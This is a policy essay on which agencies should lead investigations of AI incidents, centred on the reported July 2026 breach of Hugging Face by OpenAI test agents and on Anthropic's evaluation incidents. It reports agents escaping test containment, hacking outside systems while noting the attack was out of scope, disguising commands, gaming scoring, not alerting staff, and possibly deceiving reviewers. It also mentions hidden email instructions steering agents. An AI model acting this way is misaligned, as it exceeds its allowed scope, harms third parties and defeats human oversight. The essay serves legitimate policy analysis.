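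That first call requires much less than a reasonable indication of a crime, and a mistaken call does little harm. In February 2006 a New York drum maker developed inhalational anthrax. Health officials worked with law enforcement without handing over the lead role, and soon concluded that he had caught it from the animal hides he used.

Under the joint approach, a patient who uses illegal drugs or is in the country illegally may not say in front of an FBI agent what he would tell a doctor alone. Officials can interview him separately, but then they must decide what the doctor may pass on. Two agencies with equal standing can also disagree about when to warn the public, and a procedure for working together does not settle which agency makes the final decision.

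First suspicion would also be harder to define for AI. Epidemiologists know roughly how much salmonella to expect in an Oregon town in September, so an unusual cluster stands out. Nobody has comparable figures for how often AI agents exceed their instructions, and an agent that breaks into a server looks suspicious whatever caused the break-in.

### Who receives a report today

None of these defaults explicitly covers AI incidents. In the United States, an AI agent that breaks into another company's network has caused a cyber incident, so the FBI and CISA take their usual roles under PPD-41. Federal policy names no default lead agency for harm that doesn't endanger a computer system.

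State lawmakers have concentrated on who should receive a report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police force or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The emergency office is allowed but not required to pass reports to other state agencies or the federal government. The law does not require the office to find the cause, and it does not specify who should lead if the cause turns out to be a crime.

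New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires faster reporting. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to an office the state is setting up in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The act, too, has no rule for moving the lead to a security agency.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A voluntary code that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their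 sale and fine developers. Member states remain responsible for policing and national security. Unlike EU aviation law, the Act does not require the AI Office and national prosecutors to agree in advance how they will share evidence.

The Commission's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI may soon show how much that matters. Both companies disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, according to The Next Web's account of a Euronews report, the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Even if they are wrong, the Commission would be investigating compliance with the Act. A prosecutor in a member state could open a criminal case about the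 same events, and neither would automatically have first claim on the evidence.

### What the White House has assigned

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does not require anyone to report AI incidents or put anyone in charge of handling them. It directs the Treasury to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to form a clearinghouse that will coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

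Its section on crime is the most relevant to incidents. It requires the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers, including anyone who uses AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. This strengthens the FBI's side of an investigation but doesn't help a safety inquiry.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists a lead agency for each of the order's tasks and a deadline for every task except prosecuting AI-assisted cybercrime. It also finds that the order is unclear about funding and about which organisations should carry out certain technical work. In August five Democratic senators complained of "basic questions" about how the administration was carrying out the order, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*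 (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department went further, using a different law to impose export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Commerce withdrew the controls at the end of June but kept the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). No incident plan had given Commerce the lead. It acted because it had a legal power it could use quickly, and an agency could easily step in for the same reason in the first hours of an AI incident.

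On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its stated job is to keep America ahead in AI and to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and civil society groups, including religious ones.

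*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new role as running broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. That is a mandate to coordinate policy, and nothing in the announced terms covers incidents. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that CISA has no visible role in the project. Yet under PPD-41, CISA is the agency that would help the victims.

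The task force could still affect who leads. Under PPD-41 the intelligence director's office has a supporting role. If AI companies now deal with the government mainly through a group the director runs, they may well call that group first when something goes wrong. The intelligence director could then be in charge of a case before anyone had found that it involved a foreign state, or even an attacker. The FBI came to dominate the TWA 800 investigation in a similarly informal way.

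### Three House bills

Roll Call notes that Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so state laws and general statutes still apply. Three House bills would create federal reporting duties, but none has become law.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the co-sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), whose text dates from June. His office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* says the bill fills a gap because the government has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the U.S.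 House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on the website of Lieu's office, this was days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
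|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security |
| Normal deadline | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 7 days after the developer knows or reasonably believes it | 15 days after the company becomes aware |
| Urgent cases | Law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Faster reporting to Commerce, on terms that Commerce sets | No separate deadline |
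| Power to stop a model | Commerce may suspend or restrict it | None | Homeland Security may order a shutdown or a lesser step |
| Link to security agencies | No clause on passing incident reports to the FBI or intelligence agencies | Commerce may share reports with both | Homeland Security must consult the intelligence director before an order |

None of the three has a clause that transfers the lead of an investigation from one agency to another. They still affect who leads, because the agency that hears first usually starts first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the police could learn of a life-threatening incident two days before Commerce does. They would hear first because of the danger, whether or not anyone suspected a crime. If a malfunctioning model put lives at risk, detectives might interview the engineers before any civilian specialist knew about the incident.

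Commerce would gain more authority over the model itself. Its secretary could issue a provisional order restricting the model for up to 45 days, then a final 90-day order, renewable after a new finding. An order would have to be based on an "imminent catastrophic risk", broadly a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's model on that ground.

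This exclusive power could cause trouble in the first hours. If the FBI wanted to seize the servers running a dangerous AI agent for use as evidence, the clause would probably not stop it. If the FBI mainly wanted to shut the agent down before it killed people, the developer could argue that only Commerce had the power to do so. The clause may also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives a similar power to Homeland Security. Under the FRONTIER Act, another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to Commerce's section, which the Kill Switch Act does not do. Homeland Security might reply that its order is based on an incident that has already happened and so falls outside the clause. If Congress passed both bills as written, lawyers for the two departments would have to settle this during an emergency.

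The AI Incident Reporting Act does the most to protect candour. Commerce may share a report with police or intelligence agencies, but nobody may use it as evidence against the developer that filed it, even in a criminal case, so the FBI would have to build its case from other sources. The bill does not extend this protection to the developer's staff, so an engineer whose mistake appears in the report would still have reason to consult a lawyer. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit on evidence, and it lets state attorneys general, who can bring cases against the developer, ask to receive the reports.

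Only the Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve the model's weights and activity records after an incident, and only once Homeland Security issues an order. By then the company may have been handling the incident alone for two weeks. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a developer might argue that it need not report an agent that escaped from a test. Homeland Security could answer that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which an escaped agent has left.

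All three bills put the duty to report on developers or large providers. In the invented case of the freight company, neither the company nor the supplier whose database the agent copied would have to report anything under them. The supplier would probably call the FBI or CISA about a break-in. The model's developer might hear of it days later and write to Commerce about a possible loss of control. Two departments would then have differently labeled reports of the same incident, and the bills don't require anyone to connect them.

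The Senate has made no more progress. By late September, its bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI safety board, which he promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

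### Boards that look for causes afterwards

The United States briefly had something like an NTSB for computer networks. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, brought together officials and company experts to study major incidents. In its best-known inquiry, the board investigated a 2023 breach in which Chinese state hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud services and read US government emails. It found "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", and Microsoft said it was working on all 16 of the board's recommendations.

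That case suggests that a safety inquiry can be useful even when everyone agrees there was an attack, because naming the hackers did not explain why they had succeeded. But Egan and Nie note that the board had part-time members, few resources and no power to compel evidence. The Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025.

Australia has since created an independent Cyber Incident Review Board, partly on the American model, which reviews major cyber incidents after the event without assigning fault. Because it starts work late, it should rarely compete with the police for evidence or witnesses, but it also can't be the default lead agency. A board of this kind could publish an account of what went wrong with an AI agent, but it would not be there on the first night to copy the logs or warn other companies that use the same model.

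### Choosing a default for AI

The best argument for presuming an accident is that transferring a case to police late does less harm than starting with them. If the FBI takes priority on the third day, the safety body can give it exact copies of the logs it collected on the first. If police lead from the start, witnesses may stop talking, and their cooperation is much harder to recover. A safety body can also warn other users of the model while the cause is still uncertain. The presumption is hard to put into practice, at least in the United States, because no federal body for AI has the staff, powers and duty to do what the NTSB does at a crash site. If the lead agency cannot send anyone, the developer would be left to investigate itself.

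Giving each agency a fixed job is the safest choice for a government that needs a rule quickly, because the arrangement already exists. The FBI and CISA have worked under PPD-41 for a decade, companies know whom to call, and help can arrive before anyone knows the cause. The arrangement would suit AI incidents better if it included a safety investigation with its own claim on the evidence. Without one, agencies treat an AI agent's unprompted misbehaviour as an intrusion, and the case may close once the FBI has nobody to charge.

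Joint investigation is most attractive when the cause is hardest to determine. In the freight company's log, an AI specialist might notice that the agent had behaved oddly before it opened the email, and a detective might recognise the hidden text from another case. Working together, they could combine these findings while the evidence was fresh. But if suspicion is enough to start a joint inquiry, almost every break-in by an AI agent will qualify. Police would attend most first interviews, including those about incidents that turn out to be accidents. Investigations would be faster, but the people interviewed would be less candid.

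Presuming an accident seems the best default for finding the cause, provided that a capable safety body exists and the FBI hears of the incident at once. The joint procedure for outbreaks shows that early notice can work without a transfer. Giving each agency a fixed job is still better for stopping the harm, because CISA's help to a victim doesn't depend on who attacked it, or whether anyone did. Some cases need an exception from the start. For example, if the freight company receives a ransom demand along with the news of the break-in, presuming an accident makes little sense, and detectives should be involved from the first hour.

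Without a ransom demand, the safety body would begin that night by copying the log and the agent's working memory before anyone shut the agent down. It would send a copy to the FBI, which could use its own powers to start looking for the email's sender. The engineer would speak to the safety investigators first. Until the United States has such a body, the same call would go to the FBI and CISA, and the FBI would probably be the first to interview the engineer.

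## Why "intentional criminal act" is hard to apply to AI: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face thought it was under attack and told law enforcement. Five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had been taking a test. The NTSB–FBI rule covers only transport accidents, but its wording can be applied to this case. The answer is clear on the facts known when Hugging Face made its announcement, but disputed once OpenAI's disclosure is taken into account.

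### 16 July: an unknown attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, and moved between internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model the agent used, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a downloadable model with no restrictions. In both cases, the company assumed that an attacker had chosen the model for the job.

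An Attorney General applying the transport rule that day would easily have found its low standard met, because somebody had apparently entered a company's servers without permission and taken its credentials, and nobody had offered an innocent explanation. The FBI would therefore have taken priority.

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August makes it possible to compare what the two companies knew on each date.

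| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Not yet affected | A monitoring tool flags odd activity. Staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Detects and stops the intrusion | Has not noticed it |
| 16 July | Announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | Does not connect the news with its own tests |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
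| 19 July | Still does not know who was responsible | A new alert leads staff to the hacking test, but they see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | Works with OpenAI on the investigation | Announces that its models did it |

The two companies identified the source of the intrusion by comparing their records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among material that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face then reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. A detective with Hugging Face's files might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI without OpenAI's help, but nothing public suggests that one did.

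OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true, but the team discovered it three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the activity only after somebody had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

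Very little else about the FBI's role is public. Hugging Face did not say which agencies it had told. Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* reports that the FBI declined to comment when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". A victim's view does not bind federal prosecutors, but no criminal charge appears to have followed.

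### 21 July: the staff, the company or the model

OpenAI's announcement changed who was suspected of the intrusion, though the events on Hugging Face's servers were the same. Whether the circumstances still indicated an intentional criminal act depends on whose intent counts.

The staff who ran the test meant the agents to attack practice programs in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' instructions limited them to exploiting one specified weakness. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. If the staff's intent is what counts, there was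 no intentional criminal act and a safety body should lead.

On 21 July, however, an official would have had only OpenAI's word for this. An employee could have steered the agents, or an outsider could have tampered with the test. A cautious Attorney General could therefore have kept the FBI in the lead until someone independent had read the agents' instructions. The first outside account of those instructions appeared on 26 August.

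A company's intent is harder to define, because a company knows things only through its people. American courts generally hold a company criminally liable for what an employee does as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court also let a jury add together what different employees knew. Courts have been much more reluctant to find that a company had a criminal intent that no single employee had.

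Combining what different OpenAI employees knew would strengthen the case against the company. One internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June on-call staff learned that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the research network, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal system. They took it offline, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later. The company says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the agents' messages to each other meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company also accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Even if one person had known all of this, it would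 show only that they were aware of a risk, which supports an accusation of recklessness but not of a deliberate break-in.

The agents came closest to intent in the ordinary sense. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same (Basu, 2026, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*). Notes like these from a human intruder would be strong evidence of intent. None of the agents alerted OpenAI's staff.

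But criminal statutes apply to persons, and no American court has treated an AI system as one. The notes are also weaker evidence of intent than a burglar's would be. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and Wijk and colleagues point out that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. If the model's intent counted, the FBI would take priority even though, as with EgyptAir 990, it might have nobody to arrest.

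### Limits of the outside review

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

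Three people could not read that much in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues found errors in Sol's work and wrote that they could not rule out deliberate deception. They could not question the other model, an internal prototype that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had shut it down. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised commands it ran, though all the examples they found were small.

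OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. It could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited direct quotes from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty excerpts. The reviewers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

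The review corrected part of OpenAI's first account, which had described the agents as looking for test answers. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat undetected. But the agreed scope left out the earlier incidents during training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of its own investigation, which bear most directly on what the staff and the company knew. The only independent inquiry therefore concentrated on the agents, the only participants that cannot be prosecuted.

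Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI drew a similar conclusion in an article that Common Dreams describes in *'Urgency Is Real'*. They argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony.

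### What the hacking laws require

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American law against hacking. One of its offences covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and obtains information. Another covers a person who knowingly transmits code and intentionally causes damage. A third covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result.

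Three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) that the third offence could apply to a developer. In their view, running a very capable model on hacking tasks, with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks, could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. They also think victims may be able to sue for damages. They acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

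Their argument is difficult to make because recklessness in this offence relates to the damage, and the entry must still be intentional. OpenAI's staff may have been careless about whether the agents could get out, but that is different from intending them to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor would have to argue that ordering an attack on a practice target was enough to show intent, or that the agents' intent was also the company's. Neither argument has been tested in court.

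The case most often compared with this one is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but it multiplied much faster than he expected and made thousands of machines unusable. Morris argued that the government had to prove he had intended the damage. The appeals court ruled that, under the law at the time, prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised entry, and that they had done so.

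The security technologist Bruce Schneier asked why OpenAI was not facing CFAA charges and how its case differed from the Morris worm, which he called "also an experiment that escaped the lab" (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). One difference is that Morris released his program on purpose and designed it to enter computers where he had no account, whereas OpenAI says it meant to keep its agents contained. A prosecutor could therefore use *Morris* if OpenAI argued that it never meant to do damage, but the case would not help prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the entry.

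The same is true of *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite. Porsche sent a software update that unintentionally damaged a customer's car. The court found that the customer had adequately alleged intent, but Porsche had deliberately sent the update to that car.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorised access, and no one appears to have intended it here. The firm asks whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the person knows that the act is unauthorised, so it has much the same limit as the American offence.

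These two firms disagree less than it first appears. Mishcon de Reya thinks the agents' actions would probably have broken the CFAA if a human had performed them, and says the uncertainty arises because no person was directing them. On the facts now public, I find the case for a gap in the law more convincing than the case for liability.

The gap may narrow. Mishcon de Reya expects the next developer in OpenAI's position to find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to lower a safeguard, along with the risk assessment and who approved the decision. A company could use this record to defend itself against a charge of recklessness, and it would also be a good starting point for a safety investigator.

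Even if Congress or Parliament made reckless release a crime, a developer could commit it without intending any intrusion. A rule that copied the words "intentional criminal act" would then leave the safety body in the lead, even when prosecutors had a strong case.

### State lawyers step in

No safety body was handling the case and no prosecution was visible when state attorneys general took it up under other laws. On 4 August, fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). By then, OpenAI had wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised and started rebuilding the systems around them. This made sense for security but may have destroyed some evidence. The states' letter raised possible breaches of state and federal law, including consumer protection and privacy statutes, according to the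 Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. It does not mention a criminal investigation. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened his own inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

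California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that the company's practices are a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up related profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July.

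The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give the state full details. The state says its subpoenas produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If so, OpenAI was much more open with three invited researchers than with a government lawyer who could sue it.

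### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. The post does not mention a report to the police.

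Anthropic's staff had instructed the models to break into a fictional target and told them they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. So a person had ordered a break-in, but the models carried it out against the wrong victims. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, which would make it mostly an accident.

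The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Its code ran on 15 real systems. The third, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

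A model's mistaken beliefs are worth studying, but they are a poor basis for choosing which agency leads. If the model's intent decided, the FBI might take the Opus case while a safety body kept the Mythos case, because Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. The research model's case could be argued either way. Yet all three incidents had the same human cause, and one team could investigate them far more easily than two.

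### Triggers that do not depend on intent

A rule for AI could depend on whether a human directed the system at the victim, which investigators can check without deciding what anyone intended. This would cover a criminal who sends an agent to steal data and an employee who uses one to attack a rival. It would leave the OpenAI and Anthropic cases with the safety body. Because security testers order attacks every day, the rule should apply only if someone told the AI to attack the system that was harmed, or others like it. The main weakness is that the suspect often controls the log containing the instruction.

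A rule based on control by an outsider would cover hidden instructions, planted backdoors and stolen accounts. It matches the boundary that NIST, NSA and CISA set for control incidents, but it would not cover a rogue employee. "Outsider" would have to mean someone outside the organisation operating the AI, because everyone who might have run the agent was an outsider to Hugging Face, while OpenAI's staff were insiders to the AI system. On 16 July, however, nobody knew which organisation was operating the agent. One solution is to treat an agent as under outside control until its operator comes forward. The FBI would then have led for five days, after which it would have needed a way to hand the case back.

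Schneier imagined the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model and thought it would be an international crisis. A trigger based on a link to a foreign state would send that case to a security agency even if the intrusion was just as accidental. This is partly reasonable, since an American safety agency could not make a laboratory in Beijing hand over its logs. But the link needs a definition. A model's country of origin is weak evidence, because anyone can download an open model. Hugging Face used a Chinese one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the intrusion after commercial models refused to help. Ownership can also mislead, because a trigger limited to government hackers might miss a private company that supplies a foreign state. In August 2026 the FBI traced break-ins across the federal government to a private Chinese company that sold stolen information to China's intelligence services, according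 to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026).

Concealment by the developer is a different kind of trigger because it happens after the incident. If a developer destroys logs or lies, investigators need search warrants. The trigger would also give companies a reason to come forward. OpenAI announced its role a day after making the connection, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents six days after finding them, so neither company's conduct in July would have triggered a referral on this ground. California's allegations are harder to classify, since a company may lawfully contest a subpoena. The agents' attempts to disguise their own actions would not count unless the developer joined in. Concealment reveals little about the original cause, and a trigger based on it would miss most outside attacks.

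The broadest option is to ask whether the conduct would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. Without the word "deliberately", officials would again have to argue about intent. An official could apply this test in the first hour without knowing who was responsible. But it covers almost every break-in by an AI agent, including all of those in July. A safety body would be left with failures such as wrong drug doses, and would lose the cases other developers most need to learn from.

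| Trigger | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 21 July | Anthropic's incidents | Hidden email steers a company's agent | Employee aims an agent at a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional criminal act | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Human aimed it at the victim | Probably | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outsider controlled it | Probably | No | No | Yes | No |
| Link to a foreign state | No evidence | No | No | Only if the sender has one | Only if the employee has one |
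| Developer concealed it | No evidence | No | No | Only if the developer hides it | Only if the developer hides it |
| Crime if a person did it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human direction is the best single replacement for intent, if it covers both insiders and outsiders. It separates the July tests from real attacks, and investigators can look for it in instructions and account records. The broad test would work better as a reason to notify the FBI than to hand over the lead. If a developer ran a dangerous test carelessly and then admitted it, the safety body would keep the case, although prosecutors who suspected a crime could still open their own.

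## Choosing the standard of proof

Once the writers of a rule have chosen a trigger, such as a finding that a person aimed an AI system at the victim, they still have to decide how strong the evidence for that finding must be. They could copy "reasonably indicate" from the NTSB–FBI rule and leave officials to interpret it. A more careful method is to base the standard on the harm that each kind of mistake does.

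### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that a crime or attack caused the incident. Let M be the harm from leaving an attack with the safety agency, and F the harm from handing over an accident.

If the official keeps the case, the mistake costs M, but only if the cause was an attack. Her expected cost, meaning the cost multiplied by the chance of paying it, is p × M. If she transfers the case, the mistake costs F, but only if the cause was an accident, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Transferring is the better choice when

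p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

If leaving an attack with the safety agency is four times as harmful as handing over an accident, then M = 4, F = 1 and the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to express either harm in dollars.

The law professor John Kaplan used this reasoning in 1968 to ask how sure a jury should be before it convicts. Jellema (2025) explains in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* that if convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the formula requires the jury to be at least 91% sure of guilt.

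Critics objected that Kaplan had counted only the mistakes. Even a correct transfer to the FBI has costs, since it may delay safety warnings. M and F should therefore be defined as the differences in cost between keeping a case and transferring it. If an attack costs 5 when the safety agency keeps it and 1 when the FBI takes it, M is 4. The threshold can depend heavily on how correct decisions are valued. Jellema cites proposals that all treat a false conviction as ten times worse than a false acquittal, yet their thresholds range from 55% to 95% because they value correct verdicts differently.

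The ratio of mistaken handovers to missed attacks depends on how many incidents are attacks and on how well the evidence separates attacks from accidents. A threshold of 20% therefore doesn't mean that officials will make four mistaken handovers for every attack they miss.

### What goes into the two costs

For an AI incident, M includes whatever the attacker does while the case sits with an agency that cannot arrest anyone. He may send the same hidden instructions to other companies' agents, or copy a model's weights, which nobody can recall. M also includes evidence that only a security agency can get, such as the account records of a stranger's email provider or the contents of a rented server that will be wiped at the end of the month.

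F includes the engineer's silence, the time other operators spend running an agent with the same flaw, the detectives' wasted weeks and, if officials hint at a foreign state, a diplomatic quarrel over a bad configuration file. It also includes lost reports, because a developer who expects detectives after every disclosure may disclose less. Kaplow (2011) argues in *Burden of Proof* that choosing how much evidence to require is basically a trade-off between deterring harmful conduct and discouraging harmless conduct. Reporting an incident early is useful as well as harmless, and a rule-writer who looks at one case at a time will underestimate the harm of discouraging it.

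The rest of the rule affects how much damage each kind of mistake does. Suppose again that M is 4 and F is 1, which gives a threshold of 20%. If the FBI receives copies of the evidence on the first night, wrongly keeping the case does less damage. M might fall to 2, which raises the threshold to 33%. If instead the safety agency keeps its right to interview staff and publish after a transfer, a wrong transfer does less damage. F might then fall to 0.5, which lowers the threshold to 11%. A country that copied the American standard without the NTSB's right to go on investigating would therefore be using too low a threshold.

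An official can also wait. If a laboratory will finish decoding the hidden text tomorrow and nothing will be lost overnight, she should compare the harm of transferring the case now with the harm of leaving it where it is for one more day. Waiting a day does a lot of harm while an intruder is still inside a network, but much less once everyone has locked him out.

### Updating on evidence

The freight company's case shows how p changes as evidence comes in. The numbers here are invented. Suppose one in ten earlier break-ins by AI agents turned out to be an attack, so the odds of attack to accident are 1 to 9 before anyone opens the log.

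Investigators then find the white text in the email. It is in code, so nobody can tell yet whether it contains an instruction. It may be innocent, since marketing emails often carry hidden text that sets the preview line. Suppose such text is six times as likely to appear before a break-in caused by an attack as before an accidental one. The official then multiplies the odds of an attack by six.

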